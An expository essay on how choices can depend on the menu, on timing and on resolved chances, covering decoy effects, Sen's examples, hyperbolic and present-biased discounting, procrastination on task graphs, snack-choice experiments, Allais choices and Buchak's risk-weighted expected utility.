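People's choices can depend on the menu even when they aren't following a formal rule. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported in 1982 that adding a third product to a pair can raise the share of people who choose one of the original two, which is called the attraction effect. Liu and Trueblood, in *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, explain it with two restaurants, the first of which is more expensive but has better service. When a decoy is added that is slightly more expensive than the first and has slightly worse service, more people choose the first, called the target. In the compromise effect, from a 1989 paper by Itamar Simonson, the decoy is instead a restaurant with excellent service at a very high price. This makes the first restaurant the middle option, and again more people choose it. Simonson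 explained this partly by saying that a middle option is easy to defend to other people, because it isn't the worst on any count.

The effect can be large. Wikipedia's *Decoy effect* describes a demonstration by the psychologist Dan Ariely in which students chose between subscriptions to *The Economist*. When the options were online access, print, and a combination of the two for the same price as print alone, 16% chose online access, 84% chose the combination and nobody chose print alone. Without the print-only option, 68% chose online access and 32% chose the combination. If the two groups of students were otherwise alike, at least 52% would choose the combination from all three options but switch to online access when the print-only option, which they didn't want, was removed.

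That breaks contraction consistency on a large scale. It doesn't show that anyone was left worse off, because each student chose only once, from one menu. To end up like the farmer, a person has to see the decoy, make a plan, and then choose again after it is gone.

Hedgcock, Rao and Chen ran experiments of almost exactly this form in *Could Ralph Nader’s Entrance and Exit Have Helped Al Gore?* (2009). In one, students imagined buying beer for a barbecue. The target had a quality rating of 74 and cost $6.50, the rival was rated 63 and cost $4.40, and the decoy was rated 71 and cost as much as the target. Thirty students chose from all three, then chose again after imagining that they had come back a week later and the shop had failed to order the decoy. Another 31 saw all three beers but learned at once that they couldn't have the decoy. The target was chosen by 87% of the first group in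 their second choice and by 68% of the second group.

The comparison within the first group is more telling. No one had picked the decoy, so everyone could keep their chosen beer when it was removed. If they had behaved like the farmer, some would have switched from the target back to the rival. Only one student switched, and it was to the target. Another decoy was better and more expensive than the target, rated 82 at $8.05. Removing it raised the target's share from 74% to 87%, because everyone who had chosen the decoy switched to the target.

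People who have considered a decoy seem to keep judging the remaining options as if it were still there. Hedgcock and colleagues think the decoy makes people give more weight to the quality on which the target does well, and that this effect continues after the decoy is gone. If so, people are protected against the farmer's mistake for much the same reason as an agent that counts lost options. The evidence is thin, though. The students may simply have repeated a choice they had just made. The groups were also small, and no group was offered only two beers from the start, so it isn't clear how many would have chosen the target without ever seeing the decoy.

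The same experiments give better evidence that people don't obey separability. In a pilot study with 113 students, the options were presidential candidates rated on economic and international policy, and the decoy was stronger than the target on one or both. Of the students who could choose the decoy at first and then lost it, 39% ended up with the target, compared with 19% of those who knew from the start that they couldn't have the decoy. In a later study with 48 students and five kinds of choice, including cruises, cars and health plans, the figures were 50% and 34%. Both groups made their final choice between the same two options, but only one group had earlier been free to choose the decoy.

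Decoys don't always shift choices in the same direction, so it is uncertain how far these findings apply to other settings. Liu and Trueblood asked online workers to choose between small counting jobs that involved the same total work, such as counting shapes among 12 objects four times, 16 objects three times or 24 objects twice. In some blocks, the workers then had to do the job they had picked, so they could learn what they liked. Decoys affected choices even among people with this experience, but they made the target less popular. After a follow-up with consumer goods and gambles, Liu and Trueblood called this reversed effect quite robust, and they cite other recent studies that found reversed effects or none. Contraction consistency is broken if adding the decoy increases the rival's share, but a fall in the target's share isn't always a violation, since some people may have switched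 from the target to the decoy itself.

### The last apple

The farmer's rule leads her into a loss, and shoppers would probably be embarrassed to learn that a decoy had swayed them, but other choices that break contraction consistency seem perfectly sensible. Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without considering the agent's aims, values or norms.

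*Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) collects his examples. In the first, a party guest is offered a tray of several pears and one apple. He would like the apple, but it is rude to take the last fruit of its kind, so he takes a pear. If there had been two apples, he would have taken one. In the second, a man invites a woman he has just met to have coffee, and she accepts rather than go home. If he had added that they could also smoke marijuana, she would have gone home. In both cases, taking away an option that the person would not have chosen changes what they choose.

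The two examples differ in whether the menu gives the chooser new information. The woman cares about what kind of man she is having coffee with, and she learns this from the offer of marijuana, though in principle she could have learned it elsewhere. The guest learns nothing from the second apple. He doesn't want to take the last one, and he couldn't state that concern without mentioning what else is on the tray.

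This difference matters in a decision tree, where the agent sees the longer menu first. If the man offers marijuana and then withdraws the offer, the woman still knows what she learned from it, so she still goes home. A reversal that depends on information from the menu therefore shouldn't occur as options disappear.

The guest has no such protection. Suppose he likes apples best, then chocolate, then pears. The host offers him a chocolate now or a fruit from the tray later. The tray holds two apples, but another guest will take one before it reaches him. If he turns down the chocolate to get an apple, he will find only one left, take a pear out of politeness, and wish he had taken the chocolate.

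An older example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, also in Bhattacharyya and colleagues, resembles both the guest's case and the farmer's. An arbitrator divides gains between two people and considers how far each falls short of the most she could have got. When an extreme settlement is no longer possible, one person's maximum drops, so the arbitrator may change the award even though the old one is still available. The farmer makes the same kind of calculation about summers instead of people. It seems fair when real people are disappointed because they compare what they got with what was possible, but that reason doesn't apply to the farmer's two summers.

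The philosopher Anders Herlitz has proposed a condition to separate acceptable from unacceptable menu dependence. It rules out any decision rule under which choosing the best option can itself make that option no longer the best. The farmer's rule violates this condition because passing over rice to plant maize puts maize below sorghum. A guest who takes one of two apples doesn't violate it, because taking the apple doesn't undermine his reason for taking it. The condition is thus weaker than contraction consistency, which both the farmer and the guest violate. A defender of minimax regret can reply that maize falls below sorghum only if rice drops out of the comparison. The farmer can satisfy the condition by continuing to count rice, but she then violates separability.

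### Describing the options again

A common reply to Sen is that the guest's choices were consistent but badly described. "An apple when there is another left" and "the last apple" are different options. He prefers the first to a pear and a pear to the second, and this ranking stays the same whatever is on the tray. Broome defends this approach in general terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that if the context affects how the agent sees an option, the option's description should include that effect, and if it doesn't, the context should not change the agent's ranking.

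This works well for the guest, even in the decision tree. From best to worst, he ranks an apple with another left, chocolate, a pear, and the last apple, and this ranking never changes. His mistake was to expect that his top choice would still be available later, when the other guest was going to take one of the apples. If his tree includes the other guest's choice, he takes the chocolate, and his fixed ranking protects him from a worse outcome as it would anyone else.

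Bhattacharyya and colleagues turn the reply into a procedure. When an option $x$ appears on two menus, $A$ and $B$, they count it as two options if choosing it from $A$ differs from choosing it from $B$ in any respect that bears on the agent's concerns, and as one option otherwise. They then apply contraction consistency to the new list. For the guest, the only relevant respect is whether the fruit is the last of its kind. So if he takes an apple from two apples and three pears, but a pear from two apples and two pears, politeness can't explain the change, and he is inconsistent on the new list as well as the old.

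The procedure's strictness depends on which differences between menus count. If none do, it leaves the original rule unchanged. If every difference counts, then "an apple from two apples and three pears" and "an apple from two apples and two pears" are separate options, and no two menus have an option in common. Contraction consistency only compares menus that share an option, so no pattern of choices can violate it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that such a condition is no longer of any interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same worry about expected utility theory as a whole, which cannot set a standard for rational choice if redescribing the options can make any choice consistent with it.

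If options can be redescribed without limit, maize planted while rice seed is still on sale and maize planted after the deadline are different options, so the farmer has never reversed a preference. Yet she turned down the better sorghum seed and planted the ordinary kind, which will yield less in any weather. To call her consistent, we would have to suppose that she prefers ordinary sorghum planted after the deadline to better sorghum ordered before it.

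Bossert and Suzumura, whose work Bhattacharyya and colleagues discuss, shorten the menu instead of splitting the options. If manners forbid taking the last apple, they treat it as unavailable, and the guest takes the best of what is left. This approach rules out either much less behaviour than it seems to or too much, because people break norms when they want something badly enough. A guest who hasn't tasted a mango for five years may take the last mango but leave the last pear.

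Others keep redescription but try to limit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes empirical limits from normative ones. On the empirical approach, we should credit an agent with whatever distinctions give the best balance of simplicity and fit across all its preferences. If the guest leaves the last cake, the last chair and the last apple, politeness explains all three choices. The normative approach allows only distinctions that an agent can reasonably care about. To state such limits, Franz Dietrich and Christian List separate the properties an option has in itself, such as being an apple, from those it has in relation to its context, such as being the last one, and from properties of the context alone. A theorist can then state explicitly which properties may count as reasons. Some philosophers accept that expected utility theory rules nothing out, and use it to describe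 what agents believe and want instead of to criticise them.

Either limit relies on something besides the choices themselves, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that redescription, including their own version, does not refute Sen's main point. We cannot use the formal condition to distinguish a polite guest from a confused one without first specifying what the guest cares about.

Someone who takes preferences to be judgments can find out by asking the agent whether the difference between the two descriptions is worth anything to it. The guest would say yes, since he gives up an apple he would enjoy to avoid taking the last one. The farmer would presumably say that she doesn't care whether she bought her sorghum before or after the rice deadline, and that she certainly wouldn't give up part of her harvest for it. An economist who infers preferences from choices can't draw this distinction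 so easily, because the farmer did give up part of her harvest.

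## Preferences that change with time or with earlier choices

The farmer reversed her ranking because one of her options was no longer available. People also reverse their rankings when the options stay the same but get closer in time. This can happen to anyone who gives a reward less weight the longer she has to wait for it, unless the weight falls by the same percentage with each extra day of waiting.

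### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

Strotz separated two reasons why someone might care more or less about drinking champagne on 26 September. She may care more because it is her birthday, or less because it is months away. Of the two, only the delay can lead her to change her plans, because it shrinks as the date approaches, while her birthday stays on the same date.

Let $D(s)$ be the weight she gives to a reward $s$ days away. Today she compares a reward on day $t$ with another on day $t+1$ by using the weights $D(t)$ and $D(t+1)$. On day $t$ she compares the same two rewards by using $D(0)$ and $D(1)$. Suppose $D(1)/D(0)$ is smaller than $D(t+1)/D(t)$. If the size of the earlier reward divided by the size of the later one falls between these two ratios, she prefers the later reward today and the earlier one on day $t$. If $D(1)/D(0)$ is the larger ratio, a suitable pair makes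 her switch the other way. To rule out every such reversal, an extra day's wait must reduce the weight in the same proportion however far off the reward is:

$$D(s) = \delta^s$$

This is exponential discounting. Strotz proved the same result for his consumer in continuous time and called it the harmony case. If she decides in 1956 how to divide her spending between 1957 and 1958, she will confirm the decision in 1957 because the relative importance of the two years hasn't changed.

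An exponential discounter can be extremely impatient and still never revise a plan merely because time has passed. If her $\delta$ is 0.5 per day, for example, she gives a reward ten days away less than a thousandth of the weight she would give it today.

Psychologists often describe people's actual discounting with the hyperbola $D(s) = 1/(1+ks)$ instead, which falls steeply over the first few days and then levels off. Suppose someone can have a reward worth 60 on day 10 or a reward worth 100 on day 15. The table compares a hyperbolic discounter with $k = 0.2$ to an exponential discounter with $\delta = 0.95$.

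| Day of choice | Hyperbolic: 60 on day 10 | Hyperbolic: 100 on day 15 | Exponential: 60 on day 10 | Exponential: 100 on day 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 25 | 35.9 | 46.3 |
| 5 | 30 | 33.3 | 46.4 | 59.9 |
| 10 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 77.4 |

The hyperbolic discounter plans to wait for the larger reward but changes her mind two and a half days before the smaller one is due. For the exponential discounter, the larger reward is always worth about 1.29 times as much as the smaller one.

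In 1981, the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want later in place of $15 today. *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias* (Gravin, Immorlica and colleagues, 2016) reports median answers of $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after a decade. Someone who wanted a third more for every month of waiting would have asked for about $474 after a year. Because Thaler's respondents gave all their answers on one occasion, the answers show only that discount rates fell with delay. If the same people would answer the same way a month later, some of their preferences would reverse. Gravin and colleagues point out that someone might then plan to invest $20 next month in return for $100 in a decade, but refuse when the month is up.

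### Present bias

Economists mostly use a simpler formula that Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed in 1968. It keeps exponential discounting but multiplies everything after the present period by a further factor, $\beta$, which is below 1:

$$U = u_0 + \beta \sum_{t \geq 1} \delta^t u_t$$

If $\beta$ is 1, this is ordinary exponential discounting. If $\beta$ is lower, the person has present bias, meaning she gives extra weight to immediate costs and rewards. She compares any two future periods as an exponential discounter would, so her ranking can change only when one of those periods becomes the present.

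Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, illustrate the reversal with a person's choice between a "virtue" and a "vice". The virtue is worth 25 in the period when she receives it and 200 in the next, and the vice is worth 100 in each period. Let $\beta$ be 0.5 and $\delta$ be 1. If she chooses one period ahead, the virtue is worth 0.5 × 225 = 112.5 and the vice 0.5 × 200 = 100, so she plans on the virtue. When the time comes, the virtue is worth 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125 and the vice 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150, so she takes the vice.

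Procrastination is the same reversal applied to effort. George Akerlof described in 1991 how he put off posting a package, deciding each morning to send it the next day. Suppose posting it takes effort $c$, each day's delay is as bad for him as extra effort $x$, and he multiplies today's effort by $1/\beta$. (This has the same effect on his choices as multiplying the future by $\beta$.) Posting it today seems to take $(1/\beta - 1)c$ more effort than posting it tomorrow. If that is more than $x$, he waits. Nothing in this comparison depends on the date, so he puts it off every day until he no longer can.

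### How large the loss can become

Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, generalised Akerlof's story to any task that a person completes in steps. They represent the task as a graph, which is like a decision tree except that branches can meet again. Each node is a stage of progress, and each link is a step that takes some amount of effort. A naive chooser with present bias picks the route to the goal that looks to her like the least total effort, takes one step, and then picks again from where she is.

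In one of their examples, $\beta$ is 0.5 and there are three routes of three steps each. The second and third routes share their first step.

| Route | Cost of each step | True total | Total as she sees it at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 |
| B | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 |
| C | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 |

She starts on route B. After one step, the rest of B looks like 8 + 4 = 12 and the rest of C looks like 2 + 8 = 10, so she switches to C, which has the highest actual total of the three routes.

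Kleinberg and Oren count this as a loss because they add up the costs without any bias. But she first ranked C, at 17, above A, at 18, so when she abandoned her plan she ended up with her second choice. The outcome is worse than A only if we treat present bias as an error.

Their most dramatic example doesn't depend on that judgment. A gardener finds weeds that would take her 10 minutes to pull up. The job grows by half each day, and she has to finish it by day 10. Her $\beta$ is 0.5, so she gives future work half the weight of work today. On day 0, the job takes 10 minutes, while tomorrow's 15 minutes feel like 7.5, so she waits. On day 1, she compares 15 minutes with half of 22.5 and waits again. She keeps waiting for the same reason until day 10, when the job takes almost ten hours.

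In general, let the job take $c^i$ units of effort on day $i$. Doing it tomorrow seems to take only $\beta c^{i+1}$, which is less than today's $c^i$ whenever $c$ is below $1/\beta$. The naive gardener then postpones the job every day until day $n$, when it takes $c^n$ units instead of the 1 it would have taken at the start, a ratio that grows exponentially with the number of days. If the job more than doubled each day, she would do it immediately. A sophisticated gardener who reasoned back from the deadline would do it immediately even with the slower growth.

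By every ranking she holds along the way, ten hours of weeding on day 10 is worse than ten minutes on day 0. On day 0, she prefers the ten minutes even though she gives later work only half weight. On every later day, she would rather have already done the job.

The gardener's graph has a row of stages, one for each day the weeds remain. Each stage links to the next and to the finished job. Kleinberg and Oren call this shape a fan, and they proved that the loss can grow exponentially with the size of a graph only if the graph contains a large fan, perhaps with several neighbouring stages merged into one. Tang, Teng and colleagues (2014) found the exact limit in *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning*. If a graph contains no fan with $k$ stages, a naive chooser's total effort is at most $(1/\beta)^{k-2}$ times the minimum. When $\beta$ is 0.5 and there is no fan of five stages,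 her effort is at most eight times the minimum.

### Tasks that limit the loss

The gardener gets into trouble because each delay leaves her with more work than she started with. Gravin and colleagues studied tasks in which this can't happen, such as training for a marathon. A runner who skips a session loses fitness, but never falls below the level at which she began. Over $n$ days, a naive chooser in such a task spends at most $n$ times the minimum effort, whatever her bias. This is because no day's step takes more effort than the easiest way of finishing from that point, which never takes more effort than the easiest way of finishing from the start.

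An even stricter condition is that no step increases the remaining work, but that alone does not guarantee a smaller loss. Suppose a skier can rent skis for £30 a weekend or buy them for £300, and the season lasts 20 weekends. If he always triples present costs, buying today seems to cost £900, while renting today and buying next week seems to cost £390, so he rents all season and pays £600. If his bias varies and he sometimes sees costs as they are, he will probably buy early in the season, because one weekend without bias is enough. Gravin and colleagues prove that in tasks of this kind, the expected loss stays below a fixed multiple of the lowest cost if the bias is small enough often enough.

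Occasional days without bias help less when the work grows with delay. In another of their examples, the effort needed for a student's homework doubles each day as her memory of the lecture fades. Each day she has a one in three chance of having no bias and doing the homework. The chance that it is still undone falls by a third each day while the effort doubles, so her expected effort still grows exponentially.

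Removing options can help too. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student on a three-week course with two projects to complete. A week takes her 1 unit of effort if she does no project, 4 if she does one, and 9 if she does both. Finishing the course is worth 16, and her $\beta$ is 0.5. In the first week, she does nothing and plans one project for each of the remaining weeks. In the second week, that plan looks like 4 + 2 = 6 units of effort, while leaving both projects to the end looks like 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so she does nothing again. In the third week, the effort of 9 exceeds the reward, which now looks like 8 to her, and she drops out. If the teacher requires one project by the end of week two, she finishes the course, but such a deadline could never help a student with one fixed ranking.

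A designer can also divide a task into pieces. In *Chunking Tasks for Present-Biased Agents*, Halpern and Saraf (2023) show that the early pieces should be easier than the later ones when the task lies on the route that takes the least total effort. If a student counts immediate effort double, a nine-hour essay looks like 18 hours. Split into three hours and then six, it looks like 2 × 3 + 6 = 12 hours at the start and 2 × 6 = 12 hours after the first piece. Halpern and Saraf also prove that with enough pieces, a naive chooser's total effort is at most a fixed multiple of the minimum, even where it would otherwise be exponentially greater.

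The model assumes that anyone who switches to another route after completing the first piece gets no benefit from it, which makes finishing more attractive than it often is in practice. If the gardener pulled up a third of the weeds and then stopped, the rest would again take ten minutes to clear by the next day. Even if she did a third of the job every day and didn't finish until day 10, she would spend only about 43 minutes on it in total, compared with almost ten hours.

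Finding the right restrictions for a complicated task is hard in general. Tang and colleagues prove that choosing which steps to delete so that a naive chooser reaches a given reward is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. In *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent*, Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2026) considered a planner who wants such a person to carry out certain critical tasks without giving up. They found an efficient method for graphs that are close to trees and whose remaining routes have few different total costs.

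### When the choice itself causes the change

The gardener's ranking of Monday and Tuesday changes when Monday arrives, whatever she did on Sunday. The potential addict's ranking changes only if she takes the drug, so she can prevent the change by refusing it.

A person can form a habit without reversing any preference. A man who doesn't drink coffee may be content without it, then start drinking it and find mornings without it miserable. But going without coffee when he has never had the habit is a different outcome from going without it and getting a headache. Both before and after he started, he may have preferred the first outcome to a daily coffee, and a daily coffee to the second. Strotz allowed for such cases by letting a person's enjoyment of each moment depend in any way on what they had consumed before. A person who discounts exponentially still follows their plans, because they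 take the habit into account when making them.

The potential addict's case is different because her ranking of the outcomes reverses even though those outcomes already include everything that follows from taking the drug. Better information could have corrected a mistake about how unpleasant stopping would be, but it can't prevent this reversal.

### Expecting present tastes to last

People who know that their tastes will change still tend to underestimate how much. Economists call this projection bias, because people project their present tastes onto their future selves. A naive chooser is an extreme case, since it plans as if its ranking won't change at all. Someone with a milder bias expects a change in the right direction but underestimates its size, as when a hungry shopper buys more food than she will want after dinner.

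Read and van Leeuwen describe an experiment by George Loewenstein and colleagues in which people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a quiz. Those who chose before trying the questions were much more likely to take the chocolate than those who chose afterwards, when they were curious. Those who chose beforehand had apparently underestimated how much they would want the answers.

Read and van Leeuwen tested projection bias and present bias together. They offered staff at workplaces in Amsterdam a free snack for the following week. The choices were apples, bananas, crisps, coated nuts and two kinds of chocolate bar. Some people chose just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most would be hungry. The snack was to arrive at one of those two times. A week later, the researchers came back with all the snacks and, without mentioning the earlier choice, asked each person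 what they wanted now. The analysis covers 200 people.

People who were hungry when they chose a snack in advance were more likely to pick an unhealthy one. Among those who would get the snack in the late afternoon, 78% of the hungry people picked an unhealthy one, compared with about 55% of those who had just had lunch. For snacks due after lunch, the figures were 44% and 26%. People also made some allowance for how hungry they would be, since both groups chose more unhealthy snacks for the late afternoon.

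The change from the first week to the second was larger. About half of the 200 people ordered fruit in advance, but roughly seven in ten of those took an unhealthy snack when it was in front of them. Only about one in twenty of those who had ordered an unhealthy snack switched to fruit.

Projection bias doesn't fully explain these switches. Fifty people made both choices just after lunch, so they could have predicted their later appetite from their current one. Of these, 37 ordered fruit, and 62% of them switched a week later. Read and van Leeuwen compare those who switched to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Such smokers know how strong the craving is, but they demand more self-control from their future selves than they do from themselves now.

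The researchers inferred hunger from the time of day instead of measuring it. Ordering fruit also let people look sensible in front of a stranger without giving anything up, so some of the advance choices may not have reflected what they wanted even then. Most people who ordered fruit later reversed their choice, but the experiment doesn't show that they lost anything by doing so. Nobody turned down an option in the first week that they would have preferred to the snack they eventually took.

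### Estimates of beta

Experiments that estimate $\beta$ find less present bias for money than for other rewards. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) combined 86 studies. Its estimate of $\beta$ for money is 0.938 (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972), after correcting for selective reporting. For other rewards, the estimate is 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857). Present bias was stronger for effort than for money, and stronger still for things people consumed, such as food.

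These differences greatly affect how long the gardener might procrastinate. With a $\beta$ of 0.938, she would put off the weeding only if the job grew by less than about 7% a day, so ten days of delay could not quite double it. With a $\beta$ of 0.75, she would put it off even if it grew by up to a third a day, and after ten days the job could be almost 18 times as long. But this calculation treats each day as a new present. She could put the job off many times a day if only the next hour feels immediate, but far less often if the whole next week does.

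Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, examined 220 estimates from 28 articles that all used one method, in which people divide a budget between an earlier and a later date. They found present bias on average but large differences between studies. In experiments with money, the estimates also depended on how long people waited for the supposedly immediate payment. If "today's" money arrives tomorrow, neither payment is immediate, and someone with strong present bias may not show it. Money is also a poor test because a person with savings can have a treat today whether the experimenter pays her now or next month, so her choice between payments may be weak evidence of how she weighs present pleasure.

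### Other explanations for a reversal

Someone who abandons a plan may have learned something new, like the commuter who finds that her bicycle has a puncture. The snack choices are harder to explain this way. If unpredictable events, such as a big lunch or a stressful morning, had changed people's minds, we would expect some to switch from fruit to chocolate and others from chocolate to fruit, but nearly all the switches were from fruit to chocolate. Something that affected everyone that week could have caused this, but if people usually want chocolate when it is in front of them, they could have learned that from experience and ordered it.

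Distrust is a more serious problem for experiments with money. A participant may take £100 today over £110 next week because she isn't sure the experimenter will come back. If she thinks any delayed payment has a 10% chance of never arriving, next week's £110 is worth £99 to her. She may still prefer £110 in 53 weeks to £100 in 52, since both depend on the experimenter's return. On a single questionnaire, her answers look the same as those of someone whose $\beta$ is 0.9.

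But reasonable distrust would not make her abandon her plan a year later. If the experimenter comes back in week 52 with the £100, she has learned that he keeps his promises, and she should be more willing to wait another week for the £110. Her original preference for the £110 already allowed for the chance that he would pay in week 52 but not in week 53. To tell distrust from present bias, researchers therefore have to follow the same people over time, as Read and van Leeuwen did. Distrust can't explain their results, because someone who doubted that the researchers would return had no reason to order fruit instead of chocolate.

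Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, offer an explanation in which people neither learn anything nor change their ranking. Suppose a consumer prefers to lock her savings away so that she will spend little next month. If they stay accessible, she will spend a lot. The usual explanation is that she wants to save now but will want to spend later. In Gul and Pesendorfer's explanation, her ranking stays the same throughout. She likes spending little from a locked account best, spending a lot from an accessible account next, and spending little from an accessible account least, because resisting the temptation would be too unpleasant.

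Both accounts predict the same choices, so observing her won't show which is right. They differ over whether spending little with the money locked away is the same option as spending little with the money in reach. If the two are different options, she can still make the naive chooser's mistake by underestimating the temptation. She would leave her savings accessible, spend them, and end up with an outcome she had ranked below the locked account all along.

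## Preferences between gambles that reverse when chance events are settled

A die roll can rule out some of the possible outcomes of an agent's options without removing any of the options. An agent that maximises expected utility can plan what to do after each possible roll, and will still agree with the plan once the die has landed. Many people have preferences between gambles that can lead them to reject their own plan after the roll.

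### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known examples in 1953. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, uses a version with two pairs of gambles:

- A pays $2,500 with a chance of 33 in 34, and otherwise nothing.
- B pays $2,400 for certain.
- C pays $2,500 with a chance of 33%, and otherwise nothing.
- D pays $2,400 with a chance of 34%, and otherwise nothing.

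Many people prefer B to A but C to D. In the first pair, an extra $100 hardly seems worth the risk of winning nothing. In the second, they will probably win nothing whichever they choose, and a 33% chance feels much the same as a 34% chance, so they choose the larger prize.

But C is a 34% chance of playing A, since 34% of 33/34 is 33%, and D is a 34% chance of playing B. Both give nothing the other 66% of the time. Independence requires that mixing two gambles with the same chance of nothing leave their ranking unchanged, so anyone who prefers B to A should also prefer D to C.

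No choice of utilities gets around this. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, preferring B to A means that

$$u(2400) > \tfrac{33}{34}\,u(2500)$$

Multiplying both sides by 0.34 gives

$$0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500)$$

which means preferring D to C. Someone who simply gets little extra benefit from the last $100 should choose B and D.

### The die and the switch

Yudkowsky turns these choices into a sequence. At noon someone rolls a hundred-sided die. If it shows more than 34, the game ends and the player wins nothing. Otherwise, the outcome depends on the position of a switch at 12:05. If the switch is at Y, she gets $2,400. If it is at X, someone rolls a 34-sided die and she gets $2,500 unless the die shows 34.

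Before noon, setting X is equivalent to gamble C, and setting Y is equivalent to gamble D. After she survives the first roll, setting X is equivalent to gamble A, and setting Y is equivalent to gamble B.

The switch starts at Y. A player with the usual Allais preferences pays a penny before noon to move it to X. If the die shows 34 or less, she pays another penny to move it back and is down two pennies. If the die shows more than 34, the setting has no effect and she has wasted one penny. She would have been better off leaving the switch alone whatever the die showed, and she would agree both before and after the roll.

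When the die is rolled, she learns nothing about the switch that she hadn't already allowed for. She knew from the start that the setting would matter only if the die showed 34 or less, and if she had asked herself which setting she would want in that case, she would have answered Y. A naive chooser doesn't ask herself this, but a sophisticated one foresees the second payment, so she either leaves the switch at Y or pays for a lock that keeps it at X.

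Someone might defend her by redescribing the outcomes, as with the last apple. If winning nothing hurts more after turning down a certain $2,400 than after losing a long shot, her two preferences don't conflict. But at 12:05, with the switch at X, she would be turning down a certain $2,400 and risking the more painful outcome. If she had taken that into account before noon, she would have had no reason to pay the first penny.

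### Risk-weighted expected utility

In her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argued that preferences like these can be rational without any redescription. Her theory starts from another way of writing expected utility, which *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) sets out. Take the utility of the worst outcome, which the agent is sure to get at least. Then add each possible improvement, multiplied by the chance of doing at least that well. For a gamble that leads to $x_2$ with probability $p$ and otherwise to the worse outcome $x_1$, this gives

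$$EU = u(x_1) + p\,\big(u(x_2) - u(x_1)\big)$$

Buchak replaces the probability with a function of it, which describes the agent's attitude to risk:

$$REU = u(x_1) + r(p)\,\big(u(x_2) - u(x_1)\big)$$

The result is called risk-weighted expected utility. If $r(p) = p$, it equals expected utility. If $r(p) = p^2$, an even chance of 0 or 100 is worth 25 instead of 50, because the agent gives more weight to the worse outcome. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak treats this weighting as a third attitude, separate from how much the agent values each outcome and how likely she thinks it is.

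Suppose that $r(p) = (p + p^2)/2$ and that utility equals the number of dollars. Gamble A is then worth about 2,391 and B 2,400, while C is worth about 549 and D about 547. B is therefore preferred to A, and C to D, which are the usual Allais preferences.

Richard Pettigrew replied that expected utility theory can describe such an agent if each outcome's utility may depend on the gamble it belongs to. Buchak answers with a gamble whose outcomes have utilities of 3, 5 and 6 and probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. When $r(p) = p^2$, its risk-weighted value is 4.14. Pettigrew's method gives the outcomes new utilities of 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, which have the same ordinary expected value but rank the best outcome lowest. Subtracting 3 from the original utilities shouldn't matter, but it changes the new ones to 0, 2.2 and 1.2, which rank the worst outcome lowest. Buchak concludes that the new utilities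 don't measure anything recognisable in the agent's preferences. In any case, relabelling the outcomes wouldn't change what the agent does with a switch.

Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, doubt that Buchak's theory fits the usual Allais choices. They argue that it applies only in a "grand world" setting, where the description of an outcome covers everything the agent cares about. The value of $2,400 to her depends on the rest of her life, so even gamble B is risky when described this way. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, defends the theory's treatment of these preferences, but Thoma and Weisberg find technical and philosophical problems with her replies.

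### An offer of free information

Briggs (2015), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, objects that the theory permits an agent to adopt a dominated strategy, one that turns out worse than some available alternative whatever happens. Buchak discusses the objection using an imaginary agent, Rhoda, for whom $r(p) = p^2$. Rhoda faces another set of Allais gambles. A review of Buchak's book, also titled *Risk and Rationality*, describes their outcomes as bad, OK and good. If these have utilities of 0, 100 and 200, the gambles have the following values for her.

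| Gamble | 89% chance | 10% chance | 1% chance | Value to Rhoda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | OK | OK | OK | 100 |
| L2 | OK | Good | Bad | 99.01 |
| L3 | Bad | OK | OK | 1.21 |
| L4 | Bad | Good | Bad | 2 |

The two pairs differ only in the 89% column, where both gambles in each pair have the same outcome. Yet Rhoda prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3.

Suppose that before she chooses between L1 and L2, someone offers to tell her whether the 89% event has happened. If she listens, she gets a small bonus worth 0.5, whichever gamble she then picks.

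If the event has happened, she gets OK plus the bonus either way. If it hasn't, L1 still gives her OK for certain, but L2 now gives her a 10 in 11 chance of the good outcome, which she values at about 165, so she would take L2. Agreeing to listen therefore means ending up with L2 plus the bonus, which she values at 99.51 before learning whether the event has happened. If she refuses, she can have L1, which she values at 100.

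A sophisticated Rhoda refuses the offer and gets OK without the bonus. If she had listened and chosen L1 whatever she heard, she would have had OK plus the bonus for certain. A naive Rhoda accepts the offer, meaning to choose L1, but switches to L2 if she hears that the event hasn't happened. She ends up following a strategy that she first ranked below L1 without the bonus.

Buchak agrees that choosing a dominated strategy is irrational when the better one is available, and that a naive Rhoda is irrational. But she denies that L1 plus the bonus is available to a sophisticated Rhoda, who can never choose the whole strategy at once. When the offer comes, Rhoda can decide whether to listen, but she can't yet make her later choice. By the time she could choose L1 with the bonus, she no longer wants it.

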